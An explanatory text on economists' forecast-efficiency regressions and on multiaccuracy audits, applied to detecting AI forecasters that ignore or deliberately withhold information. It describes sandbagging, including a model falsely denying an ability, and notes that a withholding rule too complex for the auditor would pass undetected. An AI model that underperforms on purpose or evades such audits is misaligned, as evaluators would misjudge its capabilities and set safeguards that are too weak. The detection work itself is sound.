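# Predictable errors as evidence that an AI predictor is withholding or ignoring information

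## Why should a good predictor's errors be unpredictable?

A forecast is a number given for something nobody can yet observe, such as a price, a share of the vote or the probability of an event. It is efficient if it makes full use of the information the forecaster had. Economists have tested human forecasters for efficiency since the 1960s by checking whether anything a forecaster knew at the time would have predicted the forecaster's errors. The same check works on AI systems, where it bears on whether a system that predicts badly could have predicted better, which is a safety question.

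An AI forecaster is a language model, often with search tools, that produces numerical predictions. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, searches a large collection of documents and adapts its queries to earlier results. Suppose testers ask an AI forecaster for a candidate's share of the vote in each of several hundred local elections, and include a recent opinion poll in each prompt. When the results come in, they compute the forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. They find that when a poll was four points above or below the forecast, the outcome differed from the forecast by two points in the same direction, on average.

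Any forecaster can be wrong about an election, so the errors alone aren't suspicious. But it is odd that an observer with only the poll and the forecast could have predicted which way the error would probably go, because the forecaster had the poll too. The poll was part of its information set, which is everything available to it when it made the forecast: the prompt, any documents it retrieved, and whatever it retained from training.

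### Lacking, ignoring and withholding

A forecast may be less accurate than the evidence allows for three reasons. The predictor may have lacked the information. It may have ignored the information, meaning it had the information but unintentionally failed to use it. Or it may have withheld the information, meaning it had the information but deliberately left it out of the report.

In the election case, we know that the model had the polls because they were in the prompt, not because of the pattern in its errors. If the testers had saved the polls in a file that the model never opened, its errors would have followed the polls in the same way, because any information that helps predict the outcome, and that the forecaster lacks, also helps predict the forecaster's errors. Testers therefore have to use the way they ran the experiment to establish what information the predictor had. This is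 easier for someone who writes the prompt than for an economist working from old survey answers.

Withholding information is a kind of sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately performs worse on a task than it could. Raemon (2025), in *Sandbagging (AI)*, describes a system that "pretends to be less capable during training/evaluation". Some tests for sandbagging rely on the system having the ability it hides. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a principle from clinical neuropsychology. A person who does not know the answers to a forced-choice test will score at chance, so a person who scores significantly below chance must know the answers and be avoiding them.

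A model's own account of what it lacks is weak evidence. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* gives examples from Claude models. When asked whether it could draw a cat out of text characters, Claude 3 Sonnet said yes and drew one. When asked the same about a bomb, it said it had no such ability. Anthropic makes no strong claim about why or how often this happens. But it matters because developers choose safeguards based on the capabilities they measure, and a model that deliberately underperforms when measured may get safeguards that are too weak.

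The three explanations apply equally to a reward model. This is a model trained to predict which outputs people (or another judge) prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. Its forecast is a score, the outcome is the judge's verdict, and the information set includes the text being judged.

### Why accuracy and calibration do not settle it

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) defines as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04. The same paper points out that a low score does not by itself show how much information a model extracted from a question. If only 2% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster can score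 about 0.02 by answering 2% every time without reading the questions. On a set of fair coin tosses, even the best possible forecaster scores 0.25.

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. A forecaster can also be calibrated while neglecting the evidence. If 30% of events come true, a forecaster that reports 30% for every event is perfectly calibrated but has used nothing specific to any question. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) therefore measures AI forecasters by both calibration error and Brier score, and notes that lowering the first need not lower the second. To find out whether a predictor used a given piece of information, one has to compare its errors with that information.

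### The derivation

If the penalty for a forecast f of an outcome Y is the square of its error, the best forecast given the information set I is the conditional expectation, f = E[Y | I]. This is the average outcome over all cases in which the predictor would have exactly this information. For a yes-or-no event, it is the probability of the event given the information.

Now let g be any quantity that one can compute from I, such as the poll, the square of the poll, or the number of words in the prompt. The central result is that

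E[(Y − f)g] = 0.

To see why, hold the information fixed. Then f and g are both fixed numbers, and the only thing that still varies is Y. The average error is E[Y | I] − f, which is zero because f is by definition equal to E[Y | I]. Multiplying zero by g leaves zero. This is true for each possible state of the information, so it is true on average over all of them:

E[(Y − f)g] = E[g · E[Y − f | I]] = E[g · 0] = 0.

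Different choices of g give familiar properties. With g = 1, the errors average zero, so the forecast is unbiased. With g = f, the errors are uncorrelated with the forecast. If the equation holds for every function of f, the forecast is calibrated, meaning that the average outcome, given the forecast, equals the forecast (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026, *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*). Calibration is the part of efficiency that concerns only the forecast, so a forecaster can be calibrated even if its errors can still be predicted from the poll.

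A second route to the result shows what a violation costs. Suppose that E[(Y − f)g] is some number c other than zero, and add a multiple λ of g to the forecast. The mean squared error becomes

E[(Y − f − λg)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2λc + λ²E[g²].

Choosing λ = c/E[g²] lowers the mean squared error by c²/E[g²], which is more than zero. The predictor already had the information to make this correction, so its original forecast was not the best one. In the election case, let g be the gap between poll and forecast, and suppose it is always four points in one direction or the other. Then E[g²] is 16 and, since the error averages half the gap, c is 8. The best λ is one half, and the correction lowers the mean squared error by 4. If the mean squared error was 13, it falls to 9, and the typical miss shrinks from about 3.6 points to 3.

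The converse also holds. If a forecast f computed from I satisfies the equation for every g, it satisfies it for g = E[Y | I] − f, so the average squared difference between f and the conditional expectation is zero. A forecast that passed every such test would therefore be efficient.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports a real case similar to the invented one. Baseline AI models on the ForecastBench forecasting benchmark were given a prediction market's price in the prompt and scored 68.1 on an index where copying the price would have scored 70.93.

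One of the two conditions on this result is that g must come from information available when the forecast was made. Even a good forecast's errors always correlate with things people learn later, especially the outcome. An efficient forecast varies less than the outcome because the outcome includes shocks nobody could foresee, so the forecast tends to understate large changes.

The other condition is that the loss function, the rule that sets the penalty for each size and direction of error, must make the mean the best report. Delong and Wüthrich identify the losses that do this as the Bregman divergences, which include squared error (and hence the Brier score), and under mild conditions no other loss qualifies. If the penalty is instead the absolute size of the error, the best report is the median, and with lopsided outcomes even an ideal forecaster's errors will not average zero. *Forecast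 Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995) calls unforecastable errors the key property of optimal forecasts, from which all the others follow, but it goes too far for raw errors when it says the property holds whether or not the loss is quadratic.

### Weak and strong efficiency

The equation covers every function of the information set, and no tester can try them all, so economists distinguish degrees of efficiency. A forecast is weakly efficient if its errors are unrelated to the predictor's own past forecasts, and strongly efficient if they are unrelated to all the available information. Strong efficiency implies weak efficiency because that information includes the predictor's past forecasts.

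A forecaster can pass tests for predictable errors even when it withholds or ignores information. Suppose it leaves out the polls but makes perfect use of everything else. Its past forecasts contain no information from the polls, so its errors are unrelated to those forecasts, and it passes every test of weak efficiency. Only a test that includes the polls will catch the omission. Diebold and Lopez call this partial optimality, meaning that a forecast can be optimal with respect to the information used to make it, although more was available. They also conclude that nobody can test full optimality in practice. Testers can only try larger and larger sets of information, and a clean result covers only the variables they tried.

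Weak efficiency is convenient because it leaves little room for dispute about what information the predictor had. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) argues that, in surveys, a forecaster's own past revisions are the easiest information to acquire, and so the information the forecaster is most likely to have. With a language model, even this needs checking, because a new session may not have access to forecasts from an earlier one.

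### From Muth to Nordhaus

The idea that expectations should waste no information goes back to the economist John Muth. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) proposed that firms' expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". Muth argued that if the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could profit by speculating or selling forecasts until firms' expectations caught up. He was describing firms in the aggregate and did not assume that any single firm predicts perfectly.

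Muth also analyzed expectations that fall short of the hypothesis and found an ambiguity that bears directly on AI predictors. Someone who sees only the average expectation cannot tell whether firms ignored information or some of them lacked it. Suppose every firm gives the latest news half the weight it deserves. The equation for the average expectation is the same as it would be if half the firms weighed the news correctly and the other half received it one period late.

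Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out a routine test of efficiency that regresses outcomes on forecasts. An efficient and unbiased forecast has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They reasoned that a forecaster who habitually underestimates high values and overestimates low ones could reduce the error by correcting for the habit. Most of the American business forecasts they examined, from 1953 to 1963, seemed inefficient, though usually only slightly. Eight of nine slopes lay between 0.91 and 0.97, and the ninth, for forecasts of spending on plant and equipment, was about 0.6.

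William Nordhaus turned to forecasts that are revised repeatedly before a single event, and his working paper (Nordhaus 1985) related the idea to the efficiency of financial markets. Bakhshi and colleagues set out the reasoning step by step. Today's forecast error is the sum of all the revisions still to come, because the last revision brings the forecast to the outcome. If nothing known today predicts the error, and the same is true on every later day, then nothing known today predicts the next revision either. This is the martingale property, which means that the expected next belief equals the current belief. A forecaster at 40% who expects to be at 50% next week should report 50% now. Efficient forecasts make a spiky path when plotted over time, so a smooth drift towards the outcome suggests that the forecasts are inefficient.

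Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the macroeconomy, energy consumption and oil prices. If the forecasts had been efficient, their revisions would have had zero correlation with earlier ones, and chance should have split the tests roughly evenly between positive and negative correlations. Instead, 50 of the 51 tests showed the smooth pattern, a positive correlation in which an upward revision tended to follow another. Later work was less one-sided. Bakhshi and colleagues studied British fund managers' monthly inflation forecasts and found that the managers overestimated inflation on average, but their more robust tests on revisions gave no significant evidence of inefficiency. The study covered only seven inflation outcomes and used the average forecast across managers.

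Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, found that forecasters incorporate news slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes that might look inconsistent. Their revisions can show the same positive correlation whether they are slow to grasp the news, and so ignore part of it for a while, or grasp it at once but withhold some of it at first to look steady.

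## Which regressions test for efficiency, and how are they run?

Each regression in the table below checks the equation E[(Y − f)g] = 0, or something that follows from it, with a different choice of g. Y is the outcome, f is the forecast, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are successive forecasts of the same outcome by the same forecaster. The variable z is anything the forecaster knew at the time, h is a forecast from another source, and u is what the regression leaves unexplained.

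| Regression | Equation | Null hypothesis | Data needed | What the slope means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome on forecast (Mincer-Zarnowitz) | Y = α + βf + u | α = 0, β = 1 | Forecasts and outcomes | Below 1: forecasts too extreme. Above 1: too timid |
| Error on known variables | Y − f = α + βz + u | α = 0, β = 0 | Forecasts, outcomes and z | Positive: forecasts too low when z is high. Negative: too high when z is high |
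| Revision on past revision (Nordhaus) | f₃ − f₂ = α + β(f₂ − f₁) + u | α = 0, β = 0 | Three forecasts of each outcome | Positive: revisions continue in the same direction. Negative: they partly reverse |
| Error on revision (Coibion-Gorodnichenko) | Y − f₂ = α + β(f₂ − f₁) + u | α = 0, β = 0 | Two forecasts of each outcome, and the outcomes | For a single forecaster, positive: underreaction. Negative: overreaction |
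| Update on prior belief | f₂ − f₁ = α + βf₁ + u | α = 0, β = 0 | Beliefs before and after some evidence or reasoning | Positive: high beliefs rise and low ones fall. Negative: beliefs move back towards the middle |
| Outcome on two forecasts (encompassing) | Y = α + β₁f + β₂h + u | α = 0, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0 | Two forecasts of each outcome, and the outcomes | β₂ not zero: h reflects information that f missed or misused |

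### Using only forecasts and outcomes

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression uses the forecast itself as g. Clements (2022) points out in *Forecaster efficiency, accuracy and disagreement* that the forecaster obviously knew their own forecast. Zarnowitz (1992) remarks in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* that even the forecaster would often struggle to say exactly what else was in the information set.

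Suppose the slope is 0.6. When the forecast is 10 points above its average, the outcome is only 6 points above its own average, so the forecaster would do better to move its forecasts closer to their average. With a slope of 1.5, the outcome would be 15 points above average, and the forecaster should move its forecasts further from their average. The intercept has no simple meaning unless the slope is 1, so Mincer and Zarnowitz test the two together. If that joint test fails, they test the average error and the slope separately.

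They also split the mean squared error into three parts:

E[(Y − f)²] = (average error)² + (1 − β)²Var(f) + Var(u).

Adding a constant to every forecast removes the first part, and rescaling the forecasts removes the second. No linear correction based on the forecast alone can remove the third. In one set of consumption forecasts, the average error accounted for 76% of the mean squared error. In the forecasts of spending on plant and equipment, which had a slope of about 0.6, the average error accounted for only 4% and the slope for 44%.

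A correction estimated after the fact can overstate how much a forecaster could have improved, because the forecaster could not have known it in time. Clements therefore corrected the growth forecasts of 50 American forecasters using only the forecasts and outcomes that each had already seen. Before the correction, some forecasters were persistently more accurate than others. The evidence for such differences was much weaker afterwards, which suggests that the inefficiency had been large enough to affect the forecasters' relative accuracy.

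Subtracting f from both sides gives an equivalent regression of the error on the forecast, in which both coefficients should be zero. Diebold and Lopez suggest adding the square and higher powers of the forecast. These terms detect patterns of error that a straight line can miss, such as forecasts that are too high at both extremes and too low in between.

### Adding what else the forecaster knew

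A forecaster can pass the Mincer-Zarnowitz test but fail when the tester adds another variable. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) tested the average inflation forecast from 1969 to 2010 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists in the United States. The forecast alone did not predict its own errors. They then added the previous quarter's inflation, three-month Treasury bill rate, change in oil prices or unemployment rate, one at a time, and each predicted the errors.

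They had picked these variables because earlier studies had found that they worked, and they warn that a researcher who tries enough variables is bound to find one that predicts the errors. A tester can guard against this by choosing the variables before looking at the errors.

It also helps to keep the forecast in the regression. Tarassow and Schreiber (2018), in *FEP*, the manual for a package of forecast tests, include this version, which Holden and Peel proposed:

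Y = α + βf + δz + u, with α = 0, β = 1 and δ = 0 under the null hypothesis.

If all of a forecaster's predictions are too extreme, any variable correlated with them will predict the errors, even if the forecaster gave that variable the right weight relative to everything else. When the regression includes the forecast f, the coefficient δ on the variable z measures what z adds after the best rescaling of the forecast.

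A high poll raises the expected vote, so a positive δ means that the forecaster gave the poll too little weight. If z is a scandal, which lowers the expected vote, giving it too little weight produces a negative δ.

### Using successive forecasts

The Nordhaus regression uses no outcomes, so a tester can run it before any of the questions resolve. *Information Rigidities* (Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues, 2014) used it on forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, partly because statistical offices keep revising their growth figures and the regression doesn't require choosing which version to treat as the true outcome. The paper regressed each three-month revision on the revision over the previous three months. The two periods must not overlap, because a change that counted in both revisions would make them correlate even if the forecasts were efficient. At the shortest horizons, the slope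 for average forecasts was about 0.4, which means that an upward revision of one point was followed, on average, by another of about 0.4 points.

An AI forecaster might revise its forecast for each question only a few times, which would give a test on any single question little power. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) addresses the same problem with human forecasts by pooling the revisions from different events into one regression.

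The Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression compares the revision with the error that remains after it. To see what its slope measures, let m be the best forecast given the new information, and suppose the forecaster moves a share k of the way there from f₁. The revision is k(m − f₁), and the gap still to close is (1 − k)(m − f₁). The outcome differs from m only by noise that nobody could foresee, so the slope is

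β = (1 − k)/k.

Suppose the forecast was 40% and the news justifies 60%. A forecaster who stops at 50% has revised by 10 points and is still 10 points too low on average, which gives a slope of 1. A forecaster who jumps to 65% has revised by 25 points and is 5 points too high on average, which gives a slope of −0.2.

This reading holds only for a single forecaster because, as Muth showed, an average can also lag when news reaches some people late. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.23 for average inflation forecasts, as if the average moved 45% of the way to the best forecast, and they attribute it mainly to limits on information. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the regression on both average and individual forecasts for 22 economic series. The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 series, but when they pooled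 the individual forecasters' own errors and revisions, it was negative in 14. For nominal GDP growth, the slope was 0.56 for the average and −0.22 for individuals.

Anyone who averages several AI forecasters that searched for different documents should run the regression on each forecaster separately. The later forecast, f₂, also appears on both sides of the regression with opposite signs, so random noise in the recorded forecasts pushes the slope down and can make an efficient forecaster look as if it overreacts.

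The regression of updates on prior beliefs needs only two beliefs per question and no outcomes. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models as they reasoned through a question. A second model rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the text favoured a given answer at the start and end of the reasoning. If beliefs of 0.8 tend to become 0.85 and beliefs of 0.2 tend to become 0.15, the slope is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. The researchers call this pattern belief entrenchment and found it in most of the settings they tried.

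Their score uses only the slope, so it misses constant drift. A model that raised every belief by 0.05 would have a slope of zero, even though its updates would be predictable. The intercept would reveal this drift, so testers should report it too.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a related test for yes-or-no events. The martingale property implies that the next update is uncorrelated with any function of past beliefs, and they choose the function 2f₁ − 1, which measures how far the belief is from 50%. This choice has a neat interpretation because of an identity:

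(f₂ − f₁)² − [f₁(1 − f₁) − f₂(1 − f₂)] = (2f₁ − 1)(f₁ − f₂).

The first term on the left is how much the belief moved. The bracket is how much uncertainty fell, where uncertainty is measured by f(1 − f) and is largest when f is 50%. For an efficient forecaster the right-hand side averages zero, so on average beliefs should move only as much as uncertainty falls. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events and found 20% too much movement. The forecasters' beliefs tended to move back towards 50% after moving away from it.

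Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that no single function detects every fault. A forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would clearly violate the martingale property, but their test would not detect this because 2f₁ − 1 is zero at 50%.

### Comparing with a second forecast

An encompassing regression estimates how much weight each of two forecasts, f and h, should get in predicting the outcome. If f reflects everything useful in h, h gets no weight, and economists say that f encompasses h. *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* (1988) used this kind of regression to compare a survey of forecasters with two commercial forecasting firms, regressing the actual change in a variable on the changes that each had predicted.

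If the weights on the two forecasts add up to 1 and the intercept is zero, the equation simplifies to

Y − f = β₂(h − f) + u.

This is the regression of the error on the gap between the forecasts. In the election example from the previous section, h is the poll, and its weight is one half.

The second forecast, h, can get weight in the regression even if it is less accurate than the first, because it may use a fact that the better forecaster left out. To make sure the better forecaster had that fact too, the tester can compute h from numbers in the prompt with a simple statistical formula.

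### What changes for yes-or-no events

Many questions for AI forecasters have yes-or-no answers, so Y is 1 or 0 and the forecast is a probability p. If p is correct, the error is 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, so its mean is zero and its variance is p(1 − p). The equation E[(Y − f)g] = 0 does not require a continuous outcome, so ordinary least squares still gives a valid estimate of the slope.

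The standard errors need a different formula, however, because the textbook one assumes that all errors have the same variance. The variance is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and less than 0.05 for one of 95%. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 95% on 900 questions and 50% on another 100, and a tester compares the average errors of the two groups. The textbook formula gives a standard error of about 0.027 for the difference. The true figure is about 0.051, so the tester would find significant differences far too often.

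Robust standard errors solve this problem by using the size of each observation's residual instead of one variance for all observations. The package that Tarassow and Schreiber describe includes them as an option that is off by default.

Some tests do not work for probability forecasts at all. For short records, Diebold and Lopez recommend checking that about half the errors are positive. This test assumes that errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but when an event is correctly forecast at 90%, it happens nine times in ten, so nine errors in ten are positive.

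### A worked example

Suppose an AI forecaster answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gives each a 60% probability of yes. The prompt contained a favourable poll for 500 of the questions, and 350 of those resolved yes. Of the other 500, 250 resolved yes. The forecasts are calibrated, since 600 of the 1,000 questions resolved yes.

The average error is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 with a favourable poll and 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 without one. If z is 1 when there was a favourable poll and 0 otherwise, the regression of the error on z gives

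Y − f = −0.10 + 0.20z.

The slope is the difference between the two groups, and its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.50 × 0.50/500) ≈ 0.030.

The t statistic, the slope divided by its standard error, is about 6.6. If the questions are independent, an efficient forecaster would produce a value this far from zero less than once in a billion tries.

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression can't detect the problem here, because the forecast never varies, which leaves no slope to estimate, and the average error is exactly zero. The Brier score shows only a small difference: it is 0.24 for the actual forecasts and would have been 0.23 if the forecaster had said 70% with a favourable poll and 50% without one. A reader who saw only the two scores might dismiss that difference, although the forecaster was off by 10 percentage points on every question.

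### Searching many variables at once

A real prompt may contain pages of text, and the tester may not know which parts the forecaster neglected. Putting every feature of the text into one regression does not work, because with 1,000 questions and 300 irrelevant variables, ordinary least squares would "explain" about 30% of the variance in the errors by chance.

The remedy is to look for the pattern in one part of the data and test it in another:

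1. Collect variables that were fixed before the forecast, such as numbers in the prompt, the topic, the date and a numerical summary of the text.
2. Divide the questions into two parts. Questions about the same event go in the same part, because otherwise a model could learn from one question how the event turned out and seem to foresee the error on another.
3. Train a model on the first part to predict the forecast error from the variables.
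4. Without changing the model, use it to predict the errors in the second part, and regress the actual errors there on the predicted ones.

An efficient forecaster's errors have a slope of zero in the last regression. A slope near 1 means the model has found a real pattern and estimated its size correctly, and a slope between 0 and 1 usually means it has mixed a real pattern with noise. In the poll example, the model would learn to predict errors of about 0.10 and −0.10, and the slope in the second part would be close to 1. The tester has only one coefficient to test, however many variables go into the model, and this largely removes the danger that Coibion and Gorodnichenko warn about. The danger returns if the tester tries many models on the second part and reports the best.

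Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, used this method to find groups of people for whom a classifier makes systematic mistakes. They call the model that learns the errors an auditor. They used simple auditors, namely decision trees and ridge regression (linear regression that penalizes large coefficients). One classifier they audited predicted a person's gender from a photograph. Correcting the errors that the auditor had learned to predict made the classifier more accurate for minority groups, even though the auditor had no data on who belonged to which group.

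The audit worked better when its variables came from a separately trained network's summary of the photographs than when they came from the classifier's own internal representation. The same could be true of text, because a representation taken from the forecaster may leave out the information it failed to use.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Machine-learning researchers arrived at much the same conditions as the economists while working on fairness. A predictor is multiaccurate if its errors are nearly uncorrelated with every function in a chosen collection, as *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) puts the idea informally. In symbols, for a collection C and a small tolerance ε,

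|E[(Y − f)c]| ≤ ε for every c in C.

This is the equation for an efficient forecast, except that it uses a fixed list of functions instead of every possible g and allows small violations. Kim and colleagues explain that the list has to be limited because satisfying the condition for every function would require learning the outcomes exactly, which is impossible from a small sample.

The forecaster in the poll example is calibrated but not multiaccurate. If C contains the variable z, the average of (Y − f)z is half of 0.10, or 0.05, so the forecaster fails multiaccuracy for any tolerance below 0.05.

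Multicalibration is a stricter condition, which *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) describes as a combination of calibration and multiaccuracy. The errors must be nearly uncorrelated with every function in C at each forecast level, so the 30% forecasts and the 70% forecasts must each pass separately. The true probability given all the information satisfies all of these conditions.

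A predictor can be both calibrated and multiaccurate without being multicalibrated. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) treats that combination as an intermediate condition. Suppose a forecaster gives either 30% or 70%, and that equal numbers of questions fall into each of these four cells:

| | Forecast 30% | Forecast 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Poll in the prompt | 40% happen | 60% happen |
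| No poll | 20% happen | 80% happen |

Exactly 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen, as do exactly 70% of those given a 70% chance, so the forecaster is calibrated. The errors also average zero both with and without a poll. Yet the forecasts are too far from 50% when there is a poll and too close to 50% when there is none. A regression of the error on the forecast and the poll variable doesn't detect these faults, because they cancel. The tester has to add the product of the two variables, which gets a coefficient of −1.

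*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that auditing a predictor for a broad class of calibration errors is about as hard as agnostic learning, finding a rule that fits the data nearly as well as the best one in a given class without assuming that any rule fits perfectly. An audit that finds no errors is therefore only as reliable as the learning algorithm it uses. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) similarly distinguishes the functions an auditor searches during training from those for which the finished predictor meets the condition.

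Kim and colleagues make no assumption about how the predictor got its faults. They explicitly allow for one designed to make mistakes about a particular group while looking accurate overall, which is close to what a tester would worry about in an AI system that withholds information. Their method protects only groups that the auditor can learn to identify, so a system that withheld information according to a rule too complicated for the auditor to learn would pass the audit.

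## What trace does unused or withheld information leave in the errors?

Suppose two pieces of evidence bear on whether a candidate will win an election. A is +1 if the latest poll is favourable and −1 if it is unfavourable, and B is +1 or −1 in the same way for the latest fundraising figures. Each is favourable half the time, the two are independent, and the probability of a win is

P(Y = 1) = 0.5 + 0.2A + 0.2B.

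A predictor that uses both signals reports 0.9 when both are favourable, 0.1 when both are unfavourable and 0.5 when they conflict. Its expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p) over the four equally likely combinations, which is (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.09)/4 = 0.17.

A second predictor leaves out B. Its best forecasts using A alone are 0.7 after a favourable poll and 0.3 after an unfavourable one, for an expected Brier score of 0.21. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Half of the candidates given 0.7 have favourable fundraising and win 90% of the time, and the other half win 50% of the time, so 70% win overall. Likewise, 30% of the candidates given 0.3 win. The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so the predictor passes that test too.

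The omission becomes visible once the tester brings in B. The average error is 0.2 when fundraising is favourable and −0.2 when it is unfavourable, so regressing the errors on B gives a slope of 0.2, exactly the weight that B should have had. If p is the full-information forecast, each error is

Y − f = (Y − p) + 0.2B.

The first part is chance, which nobody could foresee. The second part comes from the omission, and its average square, 0.04, equals the difference between the two Brier scores.

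### Efficient use of too little information

This example is a case of a general result. Let G be any part of the information set, and suppose the predictor reports the best forecast from G, f = E[Y | G]. The proof that an efficient forecast has unpredictable errors works for any information set, so it works for G, and

E[(Y − f)g] = 0 for every g that one can compute from G.

The forecast therefore passes every test that uses only G, however much data the tester collects. These tests include the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression and every test of calibration, since f can be computed from G.

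Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, states that a forecast is calibrated only if it is the best forecast from some information set. A perfect calibration record therefore shows that the forecaster used some information well, but that information may be very limited. Satopää notes that forecasters may fail to reconcile everything they know or may conceal part of it. He argues that this unused information "may as well not exist" for someone who only wants to combine the forecasts. But it matters a great deal when judging whether a forecaster could have done better.

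Leaving out useful information always worsens the expected score of the best possible forecast. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that adding information never worsens this score, and that the score stays the same only if the forecast does too. If fundraising only repeated what the poll had shown, a predictor could leave it out without scoring worse, and its errors would show no trace of the omission.

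Partial overlap between the two sources makes the trace smaller. Suppose the poll and the fundraising figures agree 75% of the time. The best forecasts from the poll alone are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the slope of the errors on the fundraising figures falls from 0.2 to 0.15. But a predictor that dropped the fundraising figures and left the weight on the poll unchanged would still report 0.7 and 0.3, and it would fail the Mincer-Zarnowitz test with a slope of 1.5. To pass, it has to give the poll extra weight to make up for the missing figures. In an example Clements gives from economics, a variable depends on its last two values. A forecaster who uses only the latest value can still be efficient, but only by giving it a different weight from the one it has in the full formula.

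Coibion and Gorodnichenko describe two economic models of forecasters who are efficient in this limited sense. In the sticky-information model, forecasters update their information only from time to time, but use all of it when they do. In the noisy-information model, each forecaster sees the truth mixed with noise and weights each new reading by its reliability. Forecasters in both models pass the Mincer-Zarnowitz test. Bordalo and colleagues add that in the noisy-information model, an individual's revisions do not predict that individual's errors, although the average revision predicts the average error. The individual cannot react to the signals that other forecasters receive, so those signals correspond to B.

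With real forecasts too, a model that uses more information can fail a calibration test that a less informed model passes. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared two models that forecast the daily variance of returns on a stock-index future. One used price movements within each day and was significantly more accurate, but it failed the Mincer-Zarnowitz calibration test (p = 0.001). The other used less information and passed easily (p = 0.991), so anyone relying on that test alone would have chosen the less accurate forecasts.

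Dimitriadis and Puke suggest splitting the average score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones, and uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. In the election example, the full-information predictor scores 0 − 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.17, and the one that leaves out B scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.21. The omission halves discrimination and leaves miscalibration at zero. But low discrimination doesn't prove an omission, because some questions are hard to predict.

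A forecaster can also withhold information on purpose and still pass a calibration test. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who knows the true probabilities, has a stake in what the audience does, and must pass such a test. They prove that the expert can replace high and low honest forecasts with intermediate ones and still pass, as long as each intermediate forecast equals the average of the honest forecasts it replaces.

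In one weather example, each day has a 0.8 probability of having the same weather, rainy or dry, as the day before. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry day. An expert who forecasts only 60% or 40% can also appear calibrated, by saying 60% on two thirds of the days after rain and one third of the days after dry weather, and 40% on the rest. It then rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, because (2/3)(0.8) + (1/3)(0.2) = 0.6, so the forecasts and outcomes alone reveal nothing wrong. But this expert's forecasts average about 53% after rain, when the true chance is 80%, so a regression of the errors on the previous day's weather would reveal the withheld information.

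Forecasts and outcomes alone also aren't enough to identify what is missing. In the election example, a predictor that left out A would give the same mix of 0.7 and 0.3 forecasts, with the same success rates, as one that left out B or one that tossed a coin each time to decide which to leave out. Regressing the errors on A and B together distinguishes the three. The slopes on A and B are 0.2 and 0 if A is missing, 0 and 0.2 if B is missing, and 0.1 each with the coin.

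### How other distortions show up

A predictor can spoil a full-information forecast in other ways. The table shows the effect each would have in the election example with independent signals, given enough predictions for random variation to average out.

| What the predictor does | Brier score | Mincer-Zarnowitz slope | Slope of error on B | Coefficient on B with the forecast included | Regression that reveals it |
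|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the full-information forecast | 0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Leaves out B | 0.21 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Error on B |
| Hedges halfway to 50% | 0.19 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | Mincer-Zarnowitz |
| Adds random noise with variance 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.07 | Mincer-Zarnowitz |
| Goes 5 points too low on one topic in ten | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 | Error on the topic (slope 0.05) |
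| Reverses its answers | 0.49 | −1 | 0.4 | 0 | Mincer-Zarnowitz |

Adding much noise to a forecast of 0.9 would give a probability above 1, so the predictor in the table randomly adds or subtracts 0.2 only when the signals conflict and the right forecast is 0.5. That happens half the time, so the noise has an average variance of 0.02. The full-information forecasts have a variance of 0.08, so the slope is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8.

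The predictor adds this noise to its report, even though its evidence is good. In the economists' model, the noise is in the evidence, and the forecaster discounts it correctly, so the slope remains 1.

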